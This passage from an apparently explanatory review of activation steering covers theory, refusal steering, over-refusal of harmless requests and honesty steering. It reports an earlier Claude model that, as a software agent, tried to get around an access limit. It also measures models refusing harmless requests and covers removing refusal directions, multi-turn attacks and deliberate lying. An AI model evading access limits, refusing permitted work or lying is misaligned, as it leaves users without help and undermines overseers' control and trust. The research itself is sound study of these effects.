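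Each token z then has a score M(z), which is its average log probability after prompts with the trait minus its average log probability after prompts without it. Steering multiplies the token's probability by a factor that depends on this score, and the model rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

In the three-token example, the scores are 0, 1 and 0.5. A token gains probability as long as its score is above the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. But steering keeps raising that average. At α = 1 it reaches 0.5, the third token's score, so the third token's probability peaks there.

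The theorem on next-token probability generalises this. As steering strength increases, the tokens with the highest score keep gaining probability, those with the lowest score keep losing it, and every other token peaks once. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens in it. Over some range of strengths, then, words related to the trait should be likely while the model still has a variety of them to choose from. This range depends on the prompt, because the positions of the peaks do.

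The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. A theory of this kind can explain repetitive text, but it can't explain a trait that reverses, because the curve never falls.

The third theorem is about cross-entropy on the training text. For small α, its increase is

ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the scores under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over prompts. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum, where the curve is flat. In the three-token example, the variance is 0.18. The formula gives an increase of 0.09 at α = 1, close to the true value of 0.10. At α = 10 it gives 9.2 and the true value is 5.7, so it is only reliable for small pushes. The earlier experiment that steered a model to rely on supplied text fits the prediction well,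 since its KL divergence roughly quadrupled with each doubling of the coefficient.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts overall performance. This conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that the model was perfect before steering. It also applies only to average performance on training text, so a steered model can be better at admitting a mistake even if it is worse at predicting web pages.

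Tests of the predictions covered twelve concepts and eleven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then flattened at large strengths, as expected when the output no longer depends on the prompt. Single-token probabilities showed the predicted peaks, but the dominant tokens matched the theory's scores only at the final layer. The S-curve held in more than half of the cases and was less clean for lying than for joy.

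The judge in these tests counted a concept as present if the text contained any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a string of happy words would count as a success. This may be why the S-curve levels off instead of falling as Bas and Novak's trait scores did.

The scoring also produced a false reversal. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the measured trait rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise occurred because the judge scored answers full of words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions for the judge removed the dip and most of the first rise.

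### Leaving the region the model knows

*Why Steering Works* assumes that when a model handles an input well, its activations lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Additive steering moves the activations in a straight line, so a large enough push takes them off the surface. The later layers then receive activations unlike those they were trained on and process them badly.

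The paper scores two things using pairs of prepared answers, for example one restaurant review that praises the food and one that complains about it. Preference is how much likelier the praise is than the complaint. Utility is the probability of the two answers together, which drops if the model writes nonsense or a computer program instead. Both depend on a validity factor that shrinks as the steering strength m carries the activation away from the surface:

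D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the straight line meets the surface, L sets how far the push can go before validity drops, and p sets how fast it drops. Utility, in log-odds, is a constant times D(m) plus an offset. Preference is (am + b) · D(m) + c, so the push raises it and the decay lowers it.

With a and p set to 1, L set to 4 and the other constants set to 0, preference is 0.8 at m = 1, peaks at 1.0 at m = 2, and falls to 0.8 at m = 4 and 0.4 at m = 10. The curve is an inverted U, but the trait fades toward neutral without reversing. If p is one half, preference levels off as m grows, and if p is smaller, it keeps rising.

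The fitted curves match the data closely, with R² (the share of the variation a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. This is weaker support than it seems because the formula can rise, level off or fall, and it has nine adjustable numbers for preference, since positive and negative steering get separate values of m₀, L and p. The fit also uses only strengths and scores, and doesn't measure how far any activation is from a surface. Utility is also a flawed measure because it counts a good answer as a loss if it differs from both prepared ones.

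*Steering at the Source* (2026) provides some independent reason to treat the two directions separately. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when the model was steered toward an extreme persona than toward neutral behaviour. That would make sense if neutral behaviour lies where the model's activations usually are.

A better test is to move a steered activation back toward normal and see whether the text becomes readable again. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a second network on a billion activations to learn their normal distribution. They added noise to each steered activation and had this network remove it, which pulls the activation toward that distribution while keeping most of its content. For one feature about scientific testing, ordinary steering produced "the determination of the method for the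 determination of the method". With the correction, the model wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods.

Correcting the activations might just undo part of the push, so Luo and colleagues compared fluency with and without the correction at equal strength of the concept. The correction still improved fluency for positive sentiment, 500 randomly chosen features and three personas. In the sentiment tests, it helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. This is good evidence that abnormal activations cause some of the broken text. They don't cause all of it, since the sample answers for an "evil" persona scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency even with the correction. The second network also processes one token at a time, so it can't repair an unnatural combination of activations across a sentence.

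Following the curve from the start also helps. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model from predicting numbers with one average to predicting numbers with another. Steering in a straight line pushed its predictions far from any of the target distributions, while steering along the curve on which the activations lay kept them much closer.

Two pushes of equal length can do different amounts of damage, depending on which other features they overlap with. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* defines damage as the average squared change in the activation's projections onto all features other than the target. If a feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the push, a push of 10 moves its projection by 3 and a push of 20 moves it by 6, so the squared change goes from 9 to 36. On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. But any measure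 that grows with the push would correlate with falling accuracy, so the result is weak evidence for this particular formula.

The two accounts conflict over which directions are dangerous. The practical version of the collateral-damage measure gives the highest penalty to directions in which normal activations are large, because the model uses them for many features. The surface account implies that these should be among the safer directions, since movement along them tends to stay near normal activations. The accounts may describe different harms. Leaving the surface would garble the text, while moving along heavily used directions would change other behaviours but keep the text fluent.

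### Directions where small changes have large effects

A third way to find dangerous directions is to measure how sharply the output reacts to each one. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, did this for difference-of-means steering vectors. For each behaviour, they chose a token that signals it at the start of an answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as the negative log of that token's probability. They then computed the loss's curvature, or how fast its slope changes as the steering vector changes.

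Curvature matters because its effect grows with the square of the push. Suppose a push of α improves a behaviour by α, but curvature reduces that improvement by 0.1α². The net gain is 0.9 at α = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when α = 5. It falls to zero at α = 10, and any larger push makes the behaviour worse than no push at all. A researcher who measured only the slope at α = 0 could not predict this reversal.

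Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the most curvature sharp and those with the least flat. The largest curvature they measured was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They show that curvature comes mainly from how strongly the later layers amplify a small change in the activation. This amplification varies from one input to the next, so the same sharp component can push one prompt the right way and another the wrong way. The sharp directions had little overlap with those in which activations vary most, about as much as random directions would have.

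The researchers tested four behaviours at three layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 36 conditions. They report that steering along the sharp part alone reversed the behaviour in all 36, because the unwanted token was more likely than the wanted one on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. This claim is too strong, since 53 percent is close to chance and random directions scored 60 to 86 percent in most conditions. The score as defined also doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference, so it may include inputs where the unwanted token was more likely even before steering.

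Removing the sharp part of the steering vector gives more convincing evidence. This part makes up only 1 to 5 percent of the vector's squared length, so the vector that remains has a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with the original. Yet removing it improved results in all 25 comparisons on full answers. On one layer of Mistral, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

Unsteered Qwen refused 78 percent of harmful requests. The ordinary steering vector was supposed to strengthen refusal but had the reverse effect, lowering the rate to between 36 and 44 percent, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88 and 98 percent. Flipping the sign of the ordinary vector didn't work as well as using the cleaned one, so the sharp part was itself harmful.

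It is less clear what the sharp part represents. When the researchers pushed it backwards to weaken refusal, Llama refused every request. They take this as a sign that sharp directions are noise. But Llama would also refuse every request if the sharp part pointed the wrong way, because pushing it backwards would then strengthen refusal. On Qwen, the backward push often produced incoherent answers, which fits the noise explanation better.

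Removing too many directions also removes useful signal. On one Llama task, results were best with 5 directions removed and worse with 25. The method's mathematical guarantees apply at α = 1, but many of the generation tests used stronger steering.

### A reversal in fluent text

A trait can also reverse while the model is still writing clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an example from an earlier version of the model. While working as a software agent, the model had tried to get around an access limit to finish a task. The researchers resampled its behaviour in this situation many times while steering with a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". They measured steering strength as a fraction of the average activation norm at the steered layer.

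Moderate positive steering with this feature unexpectedly made the unsafe action less common, because the model increasingly stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Negative steering also made it less common, because the model didn't consider the unsafe action and worked on the task by ordinary means. The refusals appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent.

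In some other settings, a moderate push raised the rate of the bad action, and refusal became the dominant response only at higher strengths. The system card doesn't include the curves for these cases, so we don't know how large the rise was or how wide a range of strengths produced it.

Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the unsafe action and a sense that the action is wrong. On this view, a weak push mostly activates the representation of the action, while a strong push activates enough of the negative association to trigger a refusal. As support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the cosine similarity was only 0.13. That is well above what random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, though it still means the directions have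 little in common. A direct test would be to block refusals while amplifying the feature and see whether the unsafe action comes back.

The model's reaction to its own text may also contribute. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models toward topics unrelated to the user's question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped partway, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. It did this in 3.8 percent of responses, compared with under 1 percent for four smaller models. These corrections were most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weaker steering left less to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

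An unsteered model also corrected itself when McKenzie and colleagues gave it an off-topic opening to continue, so much of the self-correction seems to be a response to the text already written. A similar process could explain some of Mythos Preview's refusals, if a strong push makes the model write about danger and the model then responds to that text.

Some apparent reversals are harder to separate from breakdown. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models away from altruism in games where one player divides money with another. The models became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but beyond that they offered more money. The paper suggests that selfishness may not be the opposite direction from altruism. But coherence also fell as the steering got stronger, so some of the larger offers could be mistakes.

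### Extrapolating from small pushes

In settings where the unsafe-code feature first raises the bad action, a stronger push can lower it again because refusal takes over. A researcher who tested only a low strength would naturally, but wrongly, expect a stronger push to be worse. Another who tested only a high strength would conclude that the feature protects against the bad action, and could make things worse by turning it down to a moderate level. Neither would notice anything odd about the text. A good trait could have the reverse problem, where a weak push helps but a stronger one triggers a competing behaviour, though this experiment doesn't show that.

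Even without a reversal, a small effect at low strength doesn't guarantee a small effect at a slightly higher one. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model steering as a shift in the log-odds that a language model will act out a persona. Examples in the prompt shift the same log-odds, and the two shifts add up. Their predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on yes-or-no questions.

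On this account, a shift of 2 in log-odds raises the probability of a rare behaviour from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, but raises the probability of a more common one from 27 to 73 percent. A push that looks harmless on a short prompt could therefore abruptly change what the model does after a long conversation that has already made the behaviour more likely.

Side effects on text quality are easy to miss at low strengths too, because the cross-entropy curve is flat at zero. In the three-token example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 makes the push ten times as large and the damage about 110 times as large. Testing a wider range of strengths helps, but the spacing between them also matters. The self-corrections in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment peaked in a narrow window just below the strength at which answers usually failed, so a sweep with a few widely spaced strengths could have missed them.

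## Caution that turns into refusing harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. The trained models still sometimes comply when a user disguises a harmful request as research or fiction, and they sometimes refuse a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

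Steering toward refusal makes a model harder to trick, but it usually makes the model decline more harmless requests. At high steering strengths, the model declines nearly all of them.

### Eleven refusal directions

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on prompts it should refuse, at a token just before the answer begins. They compute directions for other traits in a similar way, but from responses instead of prompts. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, while removing it from the activations makes the model comply with harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction controls refusal.

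Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, because models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. They gathered prompts for 11 kinds of refusal. Some prompts involve harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, or need an ability the model lacks. For each kind, they subtracted the mean over 32 harmless prompts from the mean over 32 prompts that call for refusal, then scaled the result to length 1.

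Different samples of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.95. Directions for different kinds typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though those for hate speech and help with crimes were much closer, at 0.92. The "over-refusal" direction, one of the 11, has a misleading name. According to the paper's appendix, it comes from comparing unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound similar, so it doesn't represent the mistake of refusing a harmless request.

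### How the gap opens and closes

Joad and colleagues steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Their test set has 200 prompts in four groups of 50: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refuses, harmful prompts it answers, harmless prompts it refuses, and harmless prompts it answers. Because the researchers chose the prompts this way, refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal of harmless ones both start at 50 percent. An ordinary user would see far fewer mistaken refusals.

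The appendix gives Gemma's results for each direction at four strengths. These are the averages over all 11:

| Strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.2% | 23.5% | 70.7 |
| 30 | 96.2% | 55.2% | 41.0 |
| 60 | 98.7% | 85.7% | 13.0 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 2.5 |

The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts measures how well the steered model still distinguishes the two. The unsteered model refuses 50 percent of each, so the gap starts at 0. It rises to 71 points at α = 10, then almost closes by α = 100 because Gemma refuses 74 more harmless prompts in a hundred but only 5 more harmful ones. A model that refuses everything gets half of the 200 prompts right, the same as the unsteered model, so judging by overall accuracy alone, the strongest steering would appear to have no effect.

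The evidence that weak steering widens the gap is less trustworthy than the evidence that stronger steering closes it. Weak steering toward refusal should not cut refusals of harmless prompts from 50 to 23.5 percent. In the matching sweep on Llama, the unsteered model refused 44 percent of harmful prompts and 26 percent of harmless ones, although both figures should have been 50. The researchers may have sorted the prompts using a different run or a different judge. Whatever the cause, we can't tell how much of Gemma's 71-point gap existed before steering. On Llama, the gap grew only from 18 points without steering to 24 at α = 1, and was under 1 point at α = 2.5.

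A second sweep on Gemma is easier to reconcile with the stated starting point. This time Joad and colleagues built each direction from the ten sparse autoencoder features that best separated refused from answered prompts. At strengths of 10, 30 and 60, Gemma refused an average of 62, 75 and 95 percent of harmful prompts, and 49, 60 and 91 percent of harmless ones. The gap between the two rates rose from 0 to 13 and then 16 points before falling to 5. On these figures, steering makes refusals somewhat more selective at moderate strengths, but by much less than 71 points.

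### One control for whether, several for how

The 11 directions have different effects at the same α. At α = 60, the direction for help with crimes makes Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for missing information makes it refuse 47 percent. Most of the difference disappears when we compare the directions at the same level of over-refusal. The help-with-crimes direction at α = 30 and the treated-as-a-person direction at α = 60 both produce 66 percent over-refusal, and Gemma refuses 98 and 100 percent of harmful prompts, respectively. The directions mainly differ in the α they need to reach a given point on the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

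Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control for whether the model refuses, but differ in how they make it refuse. When they asked Gemma for ways to steal money from an old lady, steering with the help-with-crimes direction produced a moral objection, while steering with the missing-information direction produced a claim that the model couldn't understand the question. Across 25 harmful prompts, every refusal under the treated-as-a-person direction cited the model's nature or limits. The pattern was weaker on Llama, where the most common reason under that direction was safety, at 48 percent. The stated reason matters to users because someone who is told that a clear question was unclear will waste time rephrasing it.

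To explain why distinct directions have such similar effects, the researchers ranked the sparse autoencoder features that separate refused from answered prompts. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were on the lists for all 11 kinds. Ten of the lists used the same pool of harmless prompts, which could inflate the overlap. But the eleventh used its own harmless prompts and overlapped with the others about as much, so the shared pool can't be the main reason.

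The idea of a single control describes safety refusals in small models fairly well, but not refusal in general. One exception is the missing-information direction on Qwen, which left refusals at 50 percent on harmful prompts and 47 percent on harmless ones, so it barely controlled refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction worked nearly as well as five for refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions worked. But when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, removing even five directions did not reliably stop the refusals. Llama continued to refuse, and Qwen's text became incoherent.

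### A rule for choosing the strength

Joad and colleagues describe a simple way to pick the steering strength, α. They try a few values, such as 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60, on separate validation prompts and take the smallest at which the model refuses at least 90 percent of harmful prompts while over-refusal stays below a chosen threshold. The rule doesn't check anything else, such as the accuracy of the answers the model still gives.

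The paper doesn't give the threshold, and its results don't seem to follow the rule. By the table above, α = 10 would be enough for ten of the eleven directions, provided the threshold is at least 30 percent. With the remaining direction, the model refuses 89 percent of harmful prompts at α = 10 and more than 90 percent at α = 30. But the paper names α = 60 as the selected value for Gemma and reports its main results at α = 100, where over-refusal is between 88 and 100 percent. Results on the validation prompts may have differed from those on the test prompts, but no reasonable limit on over-refusal would allow α = 100.

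There may also be no strength that satisfies the rule. At a strength of 30, none of the directions built from sparse autoencoder features made Gemma refuse at least 90 percent of harmful prompts. At 60, nine did, but each also made it refuse at least 84 percent of harmless prompts. If the limit on harmless refusals is below 84 percent, none of the tested strengths is acceptable. Anyone who still wanted to steer with these directions would have to drop one of the two requirements or try strengths between 30 and 60.

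### The Phi-3 Mini experiment

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* showed the trade-off in 2024 in an experiment on Phi-3 Mini. The team asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens while it refused. They amplified candidates from this set and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful prompts.

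The team clamped the feature, setting it to the same value on every token, rather than adding a fixed amount to it. Clamping therefore changes the feature most on prompts where it would otherwise have been inactive. For a feature that detects requests the model should refuse, those are the harmless prompts.

The table compares two clamp values against no steering and against a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard and XSTest are collections of harmful and harmless prompts.

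| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
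| Resisting common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model safer against multi-turn attacks, which work up to a harmful request over several messages. Their success rate fell by more than 20 points at the higher clamp. But raising the clamp from 10 to 12 did more harm than good. It increased refusals by about 5 points on harmful WildGuard prompts and 28 points on harmless ones, and it halved the mathematics score. The paper calls 10 the optimal balance, although at that setting the model already refused two in five harmless WildGuard prompts.

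The system prompt stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks than either clamp and barely changed the exam scores. It did worse on XSTest, making the model refuse over half of the harmless prompts.

Refusals didn't cause the lower exam scores. Scores also fell in subjects unrelated to safety, including mathematics, and on MMLU the model came to strongly prefer answer C. To test whether refusal was to blame, the team amplified a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and found that this could lower the scores even more. The lost ability is better explained by forcing a feature to high values in this model than by caution. A repeat on Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation, since mathematics scores fell from 78.9 to 60.7 percent while refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts rose only from 3.1 to 11.9 percent.

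### Steering toward a useful alternative

A model can also be cautious by declining the harmful part of a request and offering something safe in its place. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steered toward such answers with two directions. For the refusal direction, the researchers compared harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Both sets are harmful, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what merely reflects dangerous content. For the alternative direction, they compared refusals that explain the problem and suggest something safe with one-sentence refusals, then removed the part of the result that pointed along the refusal direction.

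The two pushes change as the model writes. At token i of an answer that can have up to 512 tokens, their strengths are

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/512))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/512))

where each strength is a multiple of the raw difference between the two groups' means. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers started with 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. By token 128 the values are 0.75 and 1.5, and at the end they are 0 and 2.0. The answer starts as a firm refusal and becomes more constructive.

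Raising the starting alternative strength above about 1.0 brings no further gains and starts to undo the refusal that was supposed to come first. With the refusal strength fixed at 1.5, raising the alternative strength from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of answers containing an alternative from 32.8 to 74.6 percent. Raising it again to 1.5 reduced that share slightly, to 72.9 percent, and refusals fell from 83.9 to 80.2 percent. With a refusal strength of 0.5, the same increase from 1.0 to 1.5 caused larger drops, from 72.1 to 66.8 percent for alternatives and from 78.1 to 72.4 percent for refusals. With a refusal strength of 2.0, alternatives stayed at about 73 percent.

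This sweep didn't measure whether the alternatives were safe, and some weren't. Across four sets of harmful prompts, safe alternatives rose from 22.4 to 61.1 percent of Llama's answers at the chosen setting. But the share of alternatives that leaked harmful content also rose, from 8.6 to 18.0 percent. Because the model also offered many more alternatives, unsafe ones rose from about 2 to about 13 percent of all answers. A developer who counted leaks as a named harm might well choose an alternative strength below 1.0.

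Harmless requests came through well. Llama complied with 93.6 percent of harmless XSTest prompts both with and without steering, and Qwen 2.5 went from 96.8 to 95.2 percent. Kwon and colleagues achieved this mostly by not steering. Their method first measures whether the prompt's activations point toward refusal on average across the layers, and leaves the model alone if they don't. (AlphaSteer, another recent method, learns how to adjust the push to each input for the same purpose.)

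### Excess caution or a failure to tell the difference

Suppose a model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses when the score is above 0. In this invented example, harmful prompts have a mean score of 1 and harmless prompts a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses 84 percent of harmful prompts and 16 percent of harmless ones. If steering adds 1 to every score, the rates become 98 and 50 percent. Adding 2 gives 99.9 and 84 percent, and adding 3 makes the model refuse nearly everything. The gap between the two rates closes much as it did on Gemma, but here the cause is purely excess caution, because the scores still separate the two groups as well as before. If the model had become worse at telling the groups apart, their scores would overlap more and no cutoff would work well.

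Additive steering should mostly cause excess caution, because it gives every prompt the same push, whether or not the request is harmful. The Gemma results suggest that it also makes the model somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Over-refusal rose from 23.5 to 55.2 percent. If steering had only shifted all the scores equally, refusals of harmful prompts should have risen from 94.2 to about 99 percent, but they reached only 96.2. However, that gap is only about three prompts in a hundred, and it could also appear if the model never recognises a few harmful prompts as harmful.

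An unsteered model's mistaken refusals look more like a failure to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones than like excess caution. If they were borderline cases of the caution behind correct refusals, weakening that caution should remove them first. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by removing the harmful-refusal direction from its activations. Correct refusals fell from 65 to 20 percent, while mistaken ones fell only from 55 to 25 percent. A method that adapted to the type of task, such as translation or classification, eliminated the mistaken refusals and left correct ones at 30 percent.

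Maskey and colleagues also computed a direction from wrongly refused prompts and found a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found only about 0.10 in a similar comparison on Gemma, though their direction for mistaken refusals was less stable than their other directions. Neither figure is evidence that a mistaken refusal is simply a weaker version of a correct one. But the evidence is thin, because all 48 mistaken refusals in Maskey and colleagues' main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis, and they ran the steering test once. They also counted any refusal to translate a dangerous sentence as a mistake, which not every developer would accept.

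*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that these mistakes arise because harmful training examples also contain ordinary wording, which a model can learn to treat as a reason to refuse. The harmless prompts that models refused had activations closer to those of this wording than the harmless prompts they accepted did. On this account, a model refuses the question about the Python process because it resembles a dangerous question, however cautious the model is overall. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* notes that strengthening safety training can make this worse, because it teaches the model to refuse more of what looks dangerous.

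*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model might treat a harmless request as harmful, or classify it correctly and refuse anyway. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases, so counting refusals can't show which fault a particular model has. The paper tried to distinguish the two using internal activations, but failed.

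The data therefore suggest that the unsteered model refuses harmless requests mostly because it is poor at telling them from harmful ones, while the refusals added by strong steering come mostly from excess caution. A developer whose steered model won't explain how to kill a Python process should first try the same request on the unsteered model. If it answers, a lower α may be enough. If it also refuses, lowering α won't help, and steering away from refusal would weaken correct refusals too.

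## Honesty that costs informative answers

Steering a model toward refusal makes it answer fewer requests. Steering it toward honesty can also reduce the information it gives, since a model can avoid saying anything false by saying very little. The apparent loss depends on the test. A model can get full marks on some tests by staying silent, and some tests presented as measures of honesty measure something else.

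### Honesty and truthfulness

*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on steering, distinguishes truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means saying what the model holds to be true, even if it's wrong. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle is honest but not truthful when it gives that date.

To measure honesty, researchers need to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests a model on the same fact under a neutral prompt and under pressure to deceive. Comparing the two answers measures honesty, and comparing the neutral answer with the facts measures accuracy. The two scores can differ a lot. Using the same kind of comparison, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 86 percent accuracy and 69 percent honesty for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Qwen 2.5 model was less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B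 (50 versus 64 percent) but slightly more honest (60 versus 56 percent).

Trait directions differ in the same way. Subtracting false statements from true ones gives a direction for truth, while subtracting deceptive answers from candid ones gives a direction for honesty. Researchers sometimes build a direction for one trait and test it on the other. *Representation Engineering* steered a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters toward honesty and scored it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 35.9 to 42.4 percent with a fixed direction. The paper concludes that the model already had the knowledge to answer correctly and became more honest. That may be right, but the test can't confirm it because it compares answers only with the facts.

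### Full marks for "no comment"

*TruthfulQA* (2021) counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question therefore gets a perfect truth score, so the benchmark also scores whether answers are informative. Under the rating instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), "I am not sure" is a truthful but uninformative answer to the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, and "7 years of bad luck" counts as informative even though it isn't truthful.

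Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 falsely. After steering, it says "no comment" to 50 of the questions it got wrong and 10 of those it got right. Its truth score rises from 40 to 90 percent because "no comment" counts as truthful, but its correct answers fall from 40 to 30.

The usual combined score multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones. Here it falls from 40 percent to 36 percent (0.9 × 0.4), which understates the loss. The product would equal the share of answers that are both true and informative only if the two properties were independent, and they aren't, because every "no comment" is true but uninformative.

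### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early example of this trade-off. The researchers steered attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, has 1,024 of them. For each head, the researchers trained a classifier to tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones using only that head's output. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy on held-out examples.

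They steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. To the output of each, at every token the model writes, the method adds

α · σ · θ

where θ is the direction from the mean false answer to the mean true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the steering strength. The 48 pushes add up to one constant vector per layer, so this is additive steering applied to selected parts of the model.

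Li and colleagues chose a strength of 15 standard deviations, which is a smaller change than it sounds because each head contributes little. Pushing along random directions at 20 standard deviations moved the truth score by less than a point.

As the steering strength increased, the model's answers became more truthful, but it also replied "I have no comment" more often. The combined score rose and then fell. The table gives results at the settings the researchers chose, including for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The last column is the combined score divided by the truth score.

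| Model | Steering | True | Combined score | Implied informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 31.6% | 30.5% | 97% |
| LLaMA-7B | Steered | 49.1% | 43.5% | 89% |
| Alpaca | None | 32.7% | 32.5% | 99% |
| Alpaca | Steered | 66.6% | 65.1% | 98% |
| Vicuna | None | 55.6% | 51.5% | 93% |
| Vicuna | Steered | 88.6% | 74.0% | 84% |

Most of the improvement at these settings was real. On Vicuna, uninformative answers rose by about 9 points and true answers by 33, so extra non-answers can explain only a minority of the gain. On Alpaca, they explain almost none of it.

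A less careful version of the method shows how misleading the truth score can be. The researchers selected individual numbers scattered across all the heads instead of whole heads, keeping the total quantity the same. The truth score on LLaMA reached 55.3 percent, compared with 45.1 for whole heads, but the combined score was lower, at 39.2 against 42.3. By the same division, about 29 percent of answers were uninformative. If nearly all of those counted as true, only about 26 percent of answers were both true and informative, which is no better than without steering. Cross-entropy on web text nearly doubled, so this version also did general damage.

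The prompt made abstaining unusually easy. It included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and an example of doing so. Steering may have made the model follow this instruction more strictly. With a different prompt, steering might make answers less informative in another way, such as through hedging. Some of the published answers already hedge. When asked whether most Korean women have had plastic surgery, the unsteered model correctly answered no, while the steered model answered that there was no reliable data. Both answers counted as true. Steering also introduced a few new falsehoods, including that everyone in Japan loves anime.

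Li and colleagues checked three other question sets and found small improvements on all of them, such as from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU. This suggests that steering did not damage the model's knowledge. But these tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, so a model that would have written "I have no comment" could still score well.

### A model told to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B while instructing it to deceive. They computed a direction from 200 pairs of prompts, each with one request for a lie and one for the truth, and added multiples of it at layers 10 to 15. The model was honest 20 percent of the time without steering, 60 percent at a coefficient of +1, and never at −1.

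The paper's basic definition counts anything other than a correct answer as a lie, so a reply of "no comment" would not raise the rate. The rise to 60 percent is therefore better evidence than a truth score would be that steering recovered informative answers. MMLU accuracy fell slightly, from 61.3 percent to 59.4 at +0.5 and 59.7 at +1. Steering toward lying at −0.5 reduced it more, to 57.1.

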